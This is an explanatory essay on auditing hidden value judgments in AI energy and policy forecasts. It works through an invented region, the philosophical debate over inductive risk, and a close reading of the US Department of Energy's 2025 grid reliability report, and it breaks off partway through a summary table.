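# Surfacing Hidden Normative Premises in Quantitative AI Policy Forecasts

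## What a forecast is and what makes a premise normative

A quantitative AI policy forecast is a numerical estimate of AI's future, made to inform decisions about it. It might estimate how much electricity AI will use, when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, or how much they will add to the economy. All such forecasts rest on assumptions. An empirical assumption is a statement about how the world is or will be, which evidence could confirm or refute, such as "chips will keep getting more efficient at the historical rate". A normative premise is a statement about what is good, owed, acceptable or worth the sacrifice, which evidence alone cannot settle, such as "a country must be able to power every data center that a company wants to build". Forecasters usually list their empirical assumptions in a table or an appendix, but seldom include their normative premises. A hidden premise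 is one that the conclusion needs but the forecasters neither list nor defend. An assumption audit systematically searches a report for its premises, including hidden ones, and then tests how much depends on each.

Utilities and grid operators forecast electricity demand in their own territories, and government statisticians do the same for whole countries. Research institutes, consultancies and AI companies publish forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. Other people then act on these forecasts. Federal, state and local governments, industry and trade associations all use the projections in the *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) from the US Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency. Utilities have to act especially early. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, energy consultant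 Stephen Bessasparis writes that a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. Utilities therefore commit money long before anyone can check the forecast, and if it proves wrong, their customers may pay the difference through their bills.

### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and data centers

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts and measures load, the power customers draw at a given moment. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours and measures energy used over time. A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

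Data centers are buildings full of servers, the computers that run online services and train and run AI models. A traditional one draws 10 to 25 megawatts (0.01 to 0.025 GW). A large AI data center can draw more than 100 megawatts, which over a year is as much electricity as 100,000 households use, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) overview page *Artificial intelligence*. The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts global data center consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. Spread evenly over the year, 950 TWh is a constant draw of about 108 GW. Real load is uneven, and engineers size plants and lines for the peak, so a yearly total is not enough to work out how many power plants to build.

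### Forecast, projection, scenario

A forecast is a statement of what is likely to happen, ideally with probabilities. A projection is a calculation of what follows if stated conditions hold, such as a trend continuing. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future, with no claim that it is likely. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, makes similar distinctions. In its *Definitions and Role of Scenarios*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone brands it "most likely".

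A forecast of 950 TWh for 2030 is wrong if the actual figure is 600 TWh, whereas a projection is wrong only if it contains a calculation error. For its High Electricity Demand case, the EIA assumed that the stock of AI servers grows exponentially through 2050, with no efficiency gains beyond historical trends. The trade news site Utility Dive reported that the result was 818 TWh for data center servers in 2050, more than 16 times their 2020 use. If the number of servers levels off in 2035, the growth assumption will have failed, but the calculation will still be correct. The EIA accordingly describes its results as "not predictions of what will happen" and warns readers not to treat even its baseline as the most likely case.

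Readers tend to ignore such warnings. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, traces the habit to the 1940s, when birth rates rose unexpectedly and embarrassed the official agencies that had published population estimates. Demand for the numbers was too strong for the agencies to stop publishing them, so they began to call them projections, which protected them from blame. Users went on reading them as forecasts, reasonably assuming that a census office would not publish figures nobody could use. Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* points out that much the same happened in 2025, when news headlines about the IEA's yearly outlook relied on one scenario that the agency had expressly said was not a forecast.

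Some demographers think the disclaimer is itself the problem. Ahlburg and Lutz (1999), in *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts*, call the distinction between projections and forecasts false. A demographer could compute endlessly many projections but publishes only a handful, presumably because those seem the most likely. This is a good argument about population tables, but an agency may publish a projection for other reasons, such as to serve as an experimental control, which is how the EIA describes its baseline, or to see how the grid would cope with an extreme. The argument is strongest when one number out of many becomes the headline and someone proposes to spend money based on it. That person is using the number as a forecast, whatever its label, unless they say they are insuring against an unlikely future.

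Scenarios can also start from a goal. The IPCC separates exploratory scenarios, which project anticipated futures, from normative ones, which project prescribed futures, and adds that many scenarios mix the two. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (IEA, 2025) labels its scenarios the same way. Two exploratory scenarios follow policies that governments have enacted or announced. Two normative scenarios work backward from a chosen outcome, one of which is universal access to electricity by 2035. Because the goal is stated openly, readers who doubt that it is worth the money can dispute it directly.

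### How "will be" becomes "we need"

An invented region, Eastmark, shows how a goal can enter without being labeled as one. In 2026 its peak load is 10 GW, including 1 GW from data centers, whose load has doubled in two years. Eastmark's planners calculate that if data-center load keeps doubling every two years while all other load stays flat, data centers will draw 8 GW in 2032 and the whole region 17 GW. The plants running by then will be able to supply 12 GW. The planners write, "If growth continues, load will reach 17 GW in 2032" in the technical appendix, but "Load will reach 17 GW in 2032" in the summary. The energy minister tells the press, "We need 5 GW of new power plants by 2032."

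The summary dropped the "if" that was in the appendix, which turned a projection into a forecast. Signed contracts, chip orders and the number of past applicants who went on to build anything are all evidence about whether that step was right. At the press conference, "will reach" became "need". Even a perfect record of 2032 would not show whether that second step was right, because "need" is short for "need in order to". Eastmark needs 5 GW in order to serve everyone who asks for power. Whether it ought to serve everyone who asks is a separate question, and the minister has assumed that it should without saying so.

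The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed the same slide in moral writing. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that authors reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then suddenly put an "ought" or "ought not" in every sentence. He called the change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance, and wrote that an author who makes it owes the reader a reason. Scholars still dispute how much he was claiming. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, which R. M. Hare and others call Hume's Law, no evaluative conclusion follows validly from purely factual premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* also sets out narrower readings, on which Hume was describing how people first discover virtue and vice.

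An audit needs only the logical point, which holds however the dispute about Hume is settled. In *Hume on Is and Ought*, the philosopher Charles Pigden ties it to the general principle that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing that was not already in the premises. The logician Arthur Prior showed that this is not strictly true. "Load is 10 GW" entails "either load is 10 GW or Eastmark ought to build plants", so a conclusion can contain an "ought" that the premises lack. But this "ought" is vacuous, because the inference would be just as valid with "ban electricity" in place of "build plants". Pigden's corrected version is that no non-vacuous "ought" follows from "is" alone. A recommendation to build 5 GW of plants is not vacuous, so it depends on at least one normative premise, whether or not anybody wrote it down.

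### Supplying the missing line

Laid out in order, the minister's argument has four lines:

1. Projection: if growth continues, load will reach 17 GW in 2032.
2. Shortfall: plants will supply 12 GW, which is 5 GW too little.
3. Unstated premise: …
4. Recommendation: Eastmark should build 5 GW of new plants by 2032.

The missing line has to contain an "ought", and it has to connect a shortfall to construction. Something like this will do: "Eastmark ought to supply all the load that customers will ask for, and ought to do it by building plants." (The argument has an empirical gap as well, since line 1 is conditional and somebody must add that growth will in fact continue.)

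Writing out line 3 makes it easy to see that people who agree on every figure in the appendix could choose a different premise and reach a different recommendation. If Eastmark's first duty is to keep homes and hospitals supplied, and data centers can tolerate interruptions, the same 17 GW supports connecting data centers on terms that let the grid operator cut them off at peak. If whoever causes new costs should bear them, the recommendation is to demand large deposits from data-center developers or make them bring their own generators. Someone who thinks low bills matter more than hosting the industry would connect only what 12 GW can carry.

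Pigden gives an example of a harmless missing premise. "Fritz is a bachelor, therefore Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logical form alone, but it becomes valid if we add that a bachelor is a man who has no wife. Leaving out that premise is harmless because it is true by definition. Line 3 of the Eastmark argument looks similar, but it is not true by definition, because "projected demand" does not mean "demand that somebody ought to meet".

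Planners can avoid line 3 by making only a conditional recommendation: if Eastmark wants to serve every customer by building plants, it will have to build 5 GW. This is honest and often the right thing for a technical body to write. But it doesn't settle whether to build, because somebody still has to assert that Eastmark wants to serve every customer that way.

The empirical and normative lines can fail separately, as a case from the US Pacific Northwest shows. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, forecasters there assumed that electricity demand would keep growing 7% a year, as it had for two decades, and predicted serious shortfalls by the 1980s. In response, a public power agency in Washington State began building five nuclear reactors. The energy shocks of the 1970s broke the trend, the agency finished only one reactor, and in 1983 it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds,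 as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts. Line 1, the assumption about growth, failed. But the argument for five reactors also needed a line 3, that the region ought to cover a shortfall by building rather than by curbing use. That premise would have been just as open to dispute if demand had kept growing at 7%.

### Four cases

Whether a value judgment deserves criticism depends on whether the authors stated it, whether anyone defended or tested it, and whether the recommendation would change without it, so not every unstated one does. A premise is load-bearing if the conclusion would change without it.

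| Case | In Eastmark | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Stated and defended | The planners write that homes and hospitals must have power at all hours, give the cost of past blackouts and answer critics who find the standard too expensive | Weighs the defense |
| Stated but untested | The foreword declares that Eastmark must serve every customer, and nobody works out what follows if it serves only some | Reruns the argument without the premise |
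| Unstated but harmless | The planners silently prefer the cheaper of two plants that are alike in every other way | Notes it and moves on |
| Unstated and load-bearing | No page mentions a duty to serve all load, yet the 5 GW recommendation depends on one | Writes the premise down, then tests it |

The same premise can belong in different rows of the table for different recommendations. "Eastmark must serve all load" is harmless if the planners only want to replace a failing substation, since almost any view of what Eastmark owes its customers would support the replacement. But if they ask for 5 GW of plants, their recommendation depends on the premise. So an auditor cannot classify a premise without checking whether the recommendation depends on it.

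Harmless cases are also unavoidable, because all research relies on assumptions about what is important and how much evidence is enough. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) make this point about AI research in *Rigor in AI*. A report that listed every such assumption would be unreadable. Olteanu and colleagues object to contested, value-laden assumptions that researchers leave undisclosed and treat as neutral, which can mislead most in a field whose procedural language suggests certainty. They ask researchers to make such assumptions explicit and consider whether they are appropriate, but not to do research without values.

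That request carries over to forecasts, because a premise is not wrong just for being normative. "Hospitals should not lose power" is normative, and hardly anyone would reject it. Pigden argues that Hume's gap does not show that values are mere taste, and that Hume himself thought there were moral truths. Evidence still matters to a normative premise, though it cannot settle one alone. In August 2020 a heat wave pushed California's electricity demand above planning targets, and nearly half a million people lost power over two days. That is a good reason to care about spare capacity. How much to pay for it depends on how bad a blackout is compared with an idle power plant. Philosophers of science discuss this kind of weighing of errors under the name "inductive risk".

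A sceptic has to do that weighing too. Suppose one replies to Eastmark's minister that the AI boom is mostly hype, that load will reach only 13 GW, and that the region should therefore build nothing. The sceptic has replaced line 1 without mentioning line 3. At 13 GW Eastmark is still 1 GW short, so "build nothing" follows only if leaving some customers unserved, or making them use less, is better than paying for plants that might stand idle.

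## Finding the places where value judgments enter a forecast

Eastmark's hidden premise entered at the end, when the minister changed "will reach" to "need". Other value judgments enter much earlier, some before the forecaster has collected any data. An auditor can look for them by following the forecaster's steps in order.

### From the first choice to the press release

Forecasters begin by choosing what to measure, and that choice depends on what they think is worth knowing. Forecasts of AI progress often track scores on benchmarks, which are standardized tests for AI systems, but a forecaster who worried mainly about accidents would count accidents. Olteanu and colleagues point out that even very thorough benchmark testing reveals little about which improvements are desirable or bring real benefits once people use a system.

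The choice of boundary around a quantity can also carry a value judgment. The IEA's figure of 950 TWh for data centers in 2030 is about 3% of world electricity demand. In Virginia alone, data centers could use nearly 60% of all electricity by the same year, according to modeling by the Electric Power Research Institute that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites. Both figures may be right, but they invite opposite reactions. The choice of baseline has a similar effect, because it sets what counts as normal and so what looks like a problem. US electricity use has risen more than 4% since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, which is more than it rose in the previous 15 years. That is a surge compared with those flat years, but it is only a little over 1% a year, and utilities in the Pacific Northwest once kept up with 7% a year for two decades.

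The time horizon determines whose future a forecast takes into account. If Eastmark starts a gas plant for its data centers in 2026, the plant will open in about 2030 and customers will pay for it over decades. The planners' forecast stops in 2032, so it covers only about two years of the plant's operation and leaves out the customers who will be paying for it in 2045. A longer horizon would include them, but the planners would have to guess what AI companies will want in 2045.

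Then the forecaster picks a shape for the trend. Eastmark's data centers went from 0.5 GW to 1 GW in two years. The planners read this as doubling, which leads to 8 GW in 2032. Another planner could read it as adding 0.5 GW every two years, which leads to 2.5 GW, a regional load of 11.5 GW and no shortfall. Both curves fit the two data points exactly. Without other evidence to decide between them, planners will be tempted to choose the steeper curve if they fear blackouts more than idle plants, and the flatter one if the reverse is true.

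Forecasters next choose a central case, which could be the most likely figure or the average. Suppose Eastmark's planners give a 55% probability to 2 GW of data-center load in 2032, 30% to 8 GW and 15% to 12 GW. The most likely figure is 2 GW, but the average is 5.3 GW. With 9 GW of other load and 12 GW of supply, Eastmark has capacity to spare at the most likely figure but is 2.3 GW short at the average. Bessasparis advises planners to stop relying on a single "most likely" forecast for data centers, because the top of the Electric Power Research Institute's range is more than twice the bottom.

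A value judgment enters a forecast when forecasters apply a threshold for acceptable risk. Suppose an AI company's evaluators estimate a 1% chance that a new model will help a novice make a biological weapon, and call the risk "low". Better evidence could improve the estimate, but calling the risk "low" is a judgment about how much danger the public should bear in exchange for the model.

Forecasters also decide whose costs to count. Georgia, for instance, exempts qualifying data-center equipment from its sales and use taxes. A forecast of AI's benefit to the state that includes construction wages but omits the lost tax revenue, or any rise in the neighbors' electricity bills, gives some people's losses no weight.

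Finally, value judgments can enter through the choice of words. The difference between 17 GW and 12 GW is the same under any name, but calling it "a 5 GW shortfall" suggests that the region has too few power plants, while calling it "5 GW of excess requests" suggests that customers are asking for too much. The minister's word "need" also implies that the power ought to be supplied. Sceptics use loaded words too. Someone who forecasts how much electricity AI will "waste" has already judged that what it produces is not worth the power.

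### How sure is sure enough?

Philosophers have argued more about the risk threshold than about any of the other entry points. They call the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk", a term Carl Hempel introduced in 1965, but the best-known version of the argument is older. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that scientists make value judgments as part of their work, and not only when they choose what to study. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must first decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand far more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner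 wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously asked.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step, arguing that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test on a sample. The evidence that the batch is free of live virus may be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. A scientist who declares the batch "safe" must therefore serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead reports the probability that the batch is free of live virus, the doctor and the vet can each combine it with how bad a mistake would be in their own case.

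Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that reporting a probability of 90% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 90%, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his position and that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he thought they could not save Rudner's. He also conceded that his account looks little like ordinary science, since physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

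### One belief, three planning numbers

Jeffrey's division of labor is easy to apply to a power grid. The forecaster supplies probabilities for future load, the decision-maker judges how bad each kind of error would be, and these inputs together determine how much to build.

Suppose a planner has to choose a capacity of q gigawatts without knowing what the load will be. Every gigawatt too few costs Cu, in blackouts and lost business, and every gigawatt too many costs Co, in plants that stand idle. Let F(q) be the probability that load turns out to be q or less. Now consider adding one more thin slice of capacity on top of q. With probability 1 − F(q), load is above q, so the slice gets used and saves Cu per gigawatt. With probability F(q), the slice stands idle and costs Co per gigawatt. Adding it is worthwhile as long as

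Cu × (1 − F(q)) > Co × F(q).

As q rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, so the planner should keep adding until they are equal. Setting them equal gives Cu = (Cu + Co) × F(q), and therefore

F(q) = Cu / (Cu + Co).

The best planning number is the level that load has a Cu/(Cu + Co) probability of not exceeding, which statisticians call a quantile. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so the planner doesn't have to put a price on a blackout, only decide how many times worse it is than an idle plant.

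Suppose three planners all believe that load will follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 50 GW and a standard deviation of 15 GW.

| Cost of building too little : too much | Cu/(Cu + Co) | Distance from the mean | Planning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 standard deviations above | about 63 GW |
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 | none | 50 GW |
| 1 : 4 | 0.20 | 0.84 standard deviations below | about 37 GW |

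They disagree by some 25 GW, and no further evidence about load would explain the difference, because they do not disagree about load.

The same calculation can also recover the value judgment from a proposed figure. If a planner with this belief proposes 70 GW, load has about a 91% chance of staying below that, so the planner is treating each gigawatt of shortfall as about ten times as bad as each gigawatt of surplus. That weighting may be reasonable, but someone ought to defend it.

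Readers can work backward from a forecast to its value judgment only if they know the distribution. From a bare "63 GW" they cannot tell whether the author expects 50 GW and fears blackouts, or expects 63 GW and weighs both errors equally. Suppose a utility publishes its 63 GW as "expected load", and a regulator, taking that for the mean, applies the same 4:1 ratio again. The regulator arrives at about 75 GW. Under the utility's original distribution, that number is right only if underbuilding is about 21 times as costly as overbuilding, which neither the utility nor the regulator believes.

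Not every forecast is biased. In this example, 50 GW is an honest forecast, and 63 GW is a sensible decision for people who consider a shortfall four times as bad as an equal surplus. The mistake is calling 63 GW a forecast. A number given without explanation doesn't prove that its author has concealed anything, since many authors simply report their mean. But anyone who builds to the mean has still chosen a ratio, because with a bell curve, building exactly 50 GW is best only if a shortfall and an equal surplus are equally bad.

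The tenth missing gigawatt probably does more damage than the first, which the formula ignores, and this pushes the best number up. The damage also depends on policy. If data centers agree to switch off at peak hours, a shortage does less damage. If that lowers the ratio from 4:1 to 1:1, the plan shrinks by 13 GW without anyone changing their mind about AI.

### Judgments made before the probabilities arrive

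On Jeffrey's scheme, the minister receives a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 and decides what to do with them. But producing those figures also involves choices. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists face inductive risk throughout their work, when they choose methods, sort data and interpret results, so policymakers never see many of the choices that Jeffrey wanted to leave to them.

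Her main case is dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had eaten dioxin for two years, and regulators came to rely on it. Pathologists have examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and reached different tumor counts. In 1990 the seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some of the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that count. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may expose the public to harm, while one who calls them all malignant will protect the public better but may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally spread such errors evenly,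 but the pathologists could tell from the visible poisoning in the livers at the two higher doses.

Analysts who sort data-center developers' applications into "firm" and "speculative" face the same kind of borderline cases. Suppose they discard the doubtful applications at both extremes, which narrows the standard deviation from 15 GW to 10 GW. The minister's 4:1 ratio now yields 58 GW instead of 63, and the minister cannot tell why.

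Douglas distinguishes a direct role for values, in which they are themselves reasons for a choice, from an indirect role, in which they help decide how much risk of error to accept. Values in the direct role can properly rule out a cruel experiment, but they cannot be a reason to believe a result. An analyst may therefore demand stronger proof before striking an application off the list, on the grounds that a blackout would be worse than an idle plant, but may not keep it on the list out of a wish to see the plant built.

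The philosopher Eric Winsberg thinks that some of the value judgments in climate science can no longer be traced. Parker lays out his argument in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*. Climate scientists derive probabilities from the spread of results across today's models, which depends on thousands of past decisions about which physical processes to include and how. Evidence often did not settle those decisions, so social values influenced them, for example by making some predictions more important to get right than others. The decisions go back decades and interact in ways that nobody can now untangle, so no expert can correct the probabilities for the influence of those values.

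Parker accepts much of this but thinks Winsberg exaggerates the role of social values. Modelers may add one process before another because they already have the code for it, specialize in it, or are following a leading group. Her objection is also useful for auditing energy and AI models, many of which have long histories too. An unexplained choice is weak evidence of what the modeler wanted, but it is a reason to test how much the result depends on that choice.

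### Can careful wording keep values out?

Betz (2013), *In defence of the value free ideal*, is the main modern defense of Jeffrey's side, though it drops his insistence on probabilities. Betz argues that scientists should not justify their findings by moral or political values, because in a democracy elected institutions rather than a handful of experts should set collective goals. He grants that a scientist who must answer yes or no under uncertainty will have to weigh errors. But he argues that advisers can hedge. They can report a range, run several models, vary the significance level, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. If they weaken the claim enough, it becomes as certain as the claim that coal burns, and the remaining doubt no longer matters to any practical decision. Betz points to the IPCC's guidance for its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge,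 from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each.

Douglas had already replied, in a 2009 book that Betz quotes, that calling the remaining uncertainty too small to matter is itself a moral judgment. Betz thinks this is plainly false for sufficiently weak claims, and on that narrow point he seems right. For example, "Eastmark's load in 2032 might be anywhere from 10 to 25 GW" is a very safe claim.

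But such a hedged claim does little to help someone who has to sign a contract for a power plant this year. In *For Values in Science*, Brown centers his answer on this problem. He argues that hedging makes a claim more certain but less informative, and that how much information to give up depends on what users will do with the claim and what they stand to lose. He adds that scientists make too many judgments in reaching a result to hand them all to someone else. Betz can reply that a decision-maker sometimes needs to know only that something is possible, as when a worst case is bad enough to justify insurance. That is true, but only for some decisions, and somebody has to judge which ones.

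Brown describes a near consensus among specialists that the value-free ideal is untenable, but some still resist this view. Hatchwell's *Individual values and inductive risk* offers a new defense of Jeffrey's reply. Many practitioners would also side with Betz. For *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists about their work for the IPCC and found that they hold to value-free advice as a guiding ideal.

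An auditor does not need to settle the philosophical dispute, because both sides recommend much the same practice. Betz allows scientists to put a value judgment in the "if" part of a conditional, since they then no longer assert it, and he notes with some surprise that Douglas favors the same device. The planners in the example would write, "If each gigawatt too few is four times as bad as each gigawatt too many, we should build 63 GW." Anyone who rejects the 4:1 ratio can substitute another and get a different number.

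### Values inside the definition

Value judgments can enter a forecast through its definitions as well as through the weighing of errors. In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova uses the term "mixed claims" for scientific generalizations about things such as well-being, health and freedom, whose definitions rely on a standard of what is good. "AI will leave workers better off by 2035" is a mixed claim. A forecaster could measure "better off" by income, free time or life satisfaction, and AI might raise the first while lowering the third. Publishing a probability instead of a flat prediction would not remove the value judgment, because the forecaster would still have to choose what "better off" means. Forecasts of when "human-level" AI will arrive can involve a similar judgment, since the date depends on which human abilities the definition includes.

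Alexandrova wants scientists to have rules for using mixed claims rather than purge them. The first rule is to uncover the value assumptions in a field's methods and measures. In The Brains Blog's *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, she argues that the legitimacy of well-being research depends on researchers making their value judgments openly, including the people concerned and paying attention to conflicts between values, rather than on finding the one correct account of well-being. For a forecast about workers, that would mean asking them what they count as being better off before choosing the measure.

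## Rebuilding the argument from numbers to recommendation: the US grid report of 2025

A list of places where value judgments can enter a forecast does not tell an auditor which of them matter in a given report. A long technical report may contain hundreds of choices, and most make no difference to what its authors want done. It is quicker to start with the recommendation and work backward:

1. Copy out the recommendation, in the authors' own words if possible, and note who is supposed to do what.
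2. Find the numbers that the authors cite in support of it.
3. Trace each number to its inputs, in the methodology and appendices as well as the summary.
4. Write down the premises that the argument still lacks, and mark each one as empirical or normative.
5. Ask which premises the authors tested, meaning that they changed the premise and recalculated.

An auditor can most easily cheat when writing down the missing premises, because almost any report looks foolish if the auditor supplies a strong enough one, such as "the country must meet all demand whatever the cost". The auditor should write down the weakest premise that still supports the recommendation, because the argument fails without it.

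The Department of Energy's *Resource Adequacy Report* (2025) is a good case to practice on because it includes most of its inputs, and a remark deep in its methodology changes what its headline means. "Resource adequacy" is the engineers' term for having enough power supply to meet demand.

### What the department wanted done

On April 8, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving the Department of Energy 90 days to publish a method for finding regions with too little reserve power. The department published its report on July 7. Its summary calls for "decisive intervention" and "robust and rapid reforms" but leaves most of the details open. The executive order was more specific, telling the department to identify the plants that matter most to reliability and keep them from closing, if necessary by using section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the energy secretary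 order a plant to run in an emergency. The recommendation, then, is that the federal government should act to enlarge the power supply, including by stopping old plants from closing.

The strongest support for the recommendation is a projected hundredfold increase in the risk of power outages by 2030. The department also warns that 104 GW of plants will retire by then, and that only 22 GW of the 209 GW due to replace them will be "firm", meaning able to run at any hour in any weather.

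### Where the hundredfold increase comes from

The department simulated the grid of the lower 48 states hour by hour, divided into 23 regions. It ran the 2030 grid under the weather and plant-breakdown patterns of each of 12 years (2007–2013 and 2019–2023). For every hour, the model compares a region's load with what its own plants, its batteries and its neighbors can supply. Any shortfall counts as "unserved" energy, and the hour counts as a lost-load hour.

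The department collected estimates of data center load growth by 2030 that ranged from about 35 to 108 GW, and adopted a "midpoint" of 50 GW. The middle of that range is about 71 GW, so "midpoint" here means the median of the studies. The department also describes 50 GW as in line with central projections from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute. That is true of Berkeley, whose low and high estimates were 33 and 68 GW, but the institute's "medium" scenario has 38 GW, and its scenario near 50 GW is labeled "high".

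All other load adds 51 GW. The two kinds of growth total 101 GW, but the modeled peak rises by 115 GW, from 774 to 889 GW, and the department doesn't explain the difference. Small mismatches like this are common in long reports and rarely change the conclusion, but an auditor has to add up the figures to find them.

The 104 GW of closures include about 71 GW of coal and 25 GW of gas. The 209 GW of new capacity consists of 124 GW of solar, 32 GW of wind, 31 GW of batteries, 20 GW of gas and a small amount from other sources.

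| Case | Plants closing | New plants | Lost-load hours, average year | Lost-load hours, worst weather year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | – | – | 8.1 | 50 |
| 2030 with closures | 104 GW | 209 GW | 817.7 | 1,316 |
| 2030 without closures | none | 209 GW | 269.9 | 658 |

Dividing 817.7 by 8.1 gives 101, which is the hundredfold increase. (In a further case, the modelers added imaginary, perfectly reliable plants until each region met a target, which brought the average down to 13.3 hours.)

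The 817.7 hours include every hour in which any energy goes unserved, however little, so they don't mean that the whole country will be dark for 34 days a year. The regional figures add up to only slightly more than the national one, so the national figure seems to count every hour in which at least one region was short. The region run by PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic, has 430 such hours on its own. Measured by energy, the shortfall is 0.0465% of a year's demand. That is still more than 90 times today's share and far above the department's limit of 0.002%, so the projected shortfall is serious on either measure, but "100 times the risk of outages" describes it loosely.

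### Which inputs the department varied

The department calls its set of cases a sensitivity analysis, one that includes assumptions about load growth. In the published results, however, all the 2030 cases have the same load. The department varied which plants close and, in the case with imaginary plants, how much supply exists, but it never ran 2030 with 35 GW of new data centers, or 108 GW, or none. Laid out as a grid, half of the results are missing:

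| | 50 GW of new data centers | No new data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 104 GW of plants close | 817.7 hours | Not run |
| No plants close | 269.9 hours | Not run |

The empty column would have shown how much of the problem comes from data centers. Lost-load hours rise from 8 to 270 even when no plant closes. Supply only grows in that case, so load growth must account for the whole increase. Closures then roughly triple the hours. But closing a plant adds more lost-load hours when load is high, so nobody can work out from these results how many hours the closures would add without the new data centers.

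The regional results are mixed evidence on how much data centers contribute to the shortfalls. New York and New England were the only regions that stayed within the department's limits when plants closed, and the only ones where it had added no data-center load. But they also lost few plants, about 1 of 46 GW in New York and 2.7 of 40 GW in New England. The Midwestern region run by the grid operator MISO gets 6 GW of new data centers and has no lost-load hours if no plants close, but 38 a year if 32 GW close. Some of those hours would probably remain without new data centers, because the region gains only 21 GW of new capacity, most of it solar.

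The department also counted new plants and closing plants by different standards. A new plant had to be "very mature", which in practice meant something like a signed agreement to connect to the grid. A closure counted if the owner had announced it publicly, even without formally notifying the grid operator. In an appendix, the department acknowledges that its rule for new plants "results in minimal capacity additions beyond 2026", but it never tested a looser one. The rule is easier to defend for gas plants than for batteries, which developers can install much faster.

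### The load that would never connect

The most important sentence in the report is on page 14, among the definitions of its reliability measures. The department explains there that unserved energy represents "the unrealizable AI and data center load growth under the given assumptions", and does not mean that grid operators would let load growth endanger the system. The summary makes the point more weakly, saying that the department's estimate of missing capacity shows either a gap in supply or the amount of large load "that will be unable to interconnect".

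A grid operator that lacks the power for a new data center can refuse to connect it, or make it wait. If operators do that, the 818 hours of shortage will not happen. What will happen is that some data centers open late, open elsewhere or never open. Whether that is a reason to keep a coal plant running depends on how much those data centers matter. The argument as a whole looks like this:

1. Projection: if 50 GW of new data centers connect along with 51 GW of other load, 104 GW of plants close, and few new plants open beyond those already under way, some part of the grid will be short of power for about 818 hours in 2030.
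2. The department's own remark: grid operators will not let that happen, so some of the data centers will not get power.
3. Unstated premise: new data center load must be served, even if that means keeping open plants that their owners plan to close.
4. Recommendation: the government should intervene, including by stopping closures.

The headline about outages obscures the unstated premise. Almost no one wants blackouts, so a hundredfold rise in outages seems to justify intervention without further argument. But if operators can turn data centers away, the case for intervening has to rest on the value of serving data centers, which people disagree about far more than blackouts.

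The department could avoid the premise. Its remark about "unrealizable" load is too sweeping, since the current system has 8.1 lost-load hours before any of the new data centers exist. If closures alone would leave existing homes and hospitals without power, the uncontroversial premise that they should have power would be enough to justify keeping some plants open. The Midwestern results suggest that closures alone might have this effect in places. But the case that would show it, with closures and no new data centers, is one of the two that the department did not run.

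In a fact sheet released with the report, the Department of Energy presented the premise as a requirement, writing that "an additional 100 GW of new peak hour supply is needed by 2030". That is roughly the expected growth in load, 50 GW from data centers and 51 GW from everything else, so calling it "needed" assumes that all of the growth should be served, as the minister's use of the word did in Eastmark. The fact sheet omits the remark about unrealizable load. It also states that reliability "deteriorates in all regions", although New England has no shortfall in any of the report's cases.

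The report puts the missing capacity at 23 GW, on top of the plants already on the way. The department contradicts itself about whether that figure accounts for plant closures. The text defines the case as including them, but the results table is headed "No Plant Closures". The modelers adjusted the figure by hand over 15 runs and warn that it isn't the minimum needed.

To explain why data centers matter, the department warns on the first page of the summary that failing to power "the data centers needed to win the AI arms race" could leave adversary nations in control of digital norms and infrastructure. Whether such a race exists and whether the United States must win it are separate questions. The modeling assumptions cover things like weather, outages, storage and transmission, but not the race. The department also doesn't estimate how many gigawatts winning would take. The 50 GW figure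 is a median of projections of what the industry will use, and the country might need much less or much more than that to stay ahead.

| Premise | Listed as an assumption? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| 104 GW of plants will close by 2030 | Yes | Yes, against a case with no closures |
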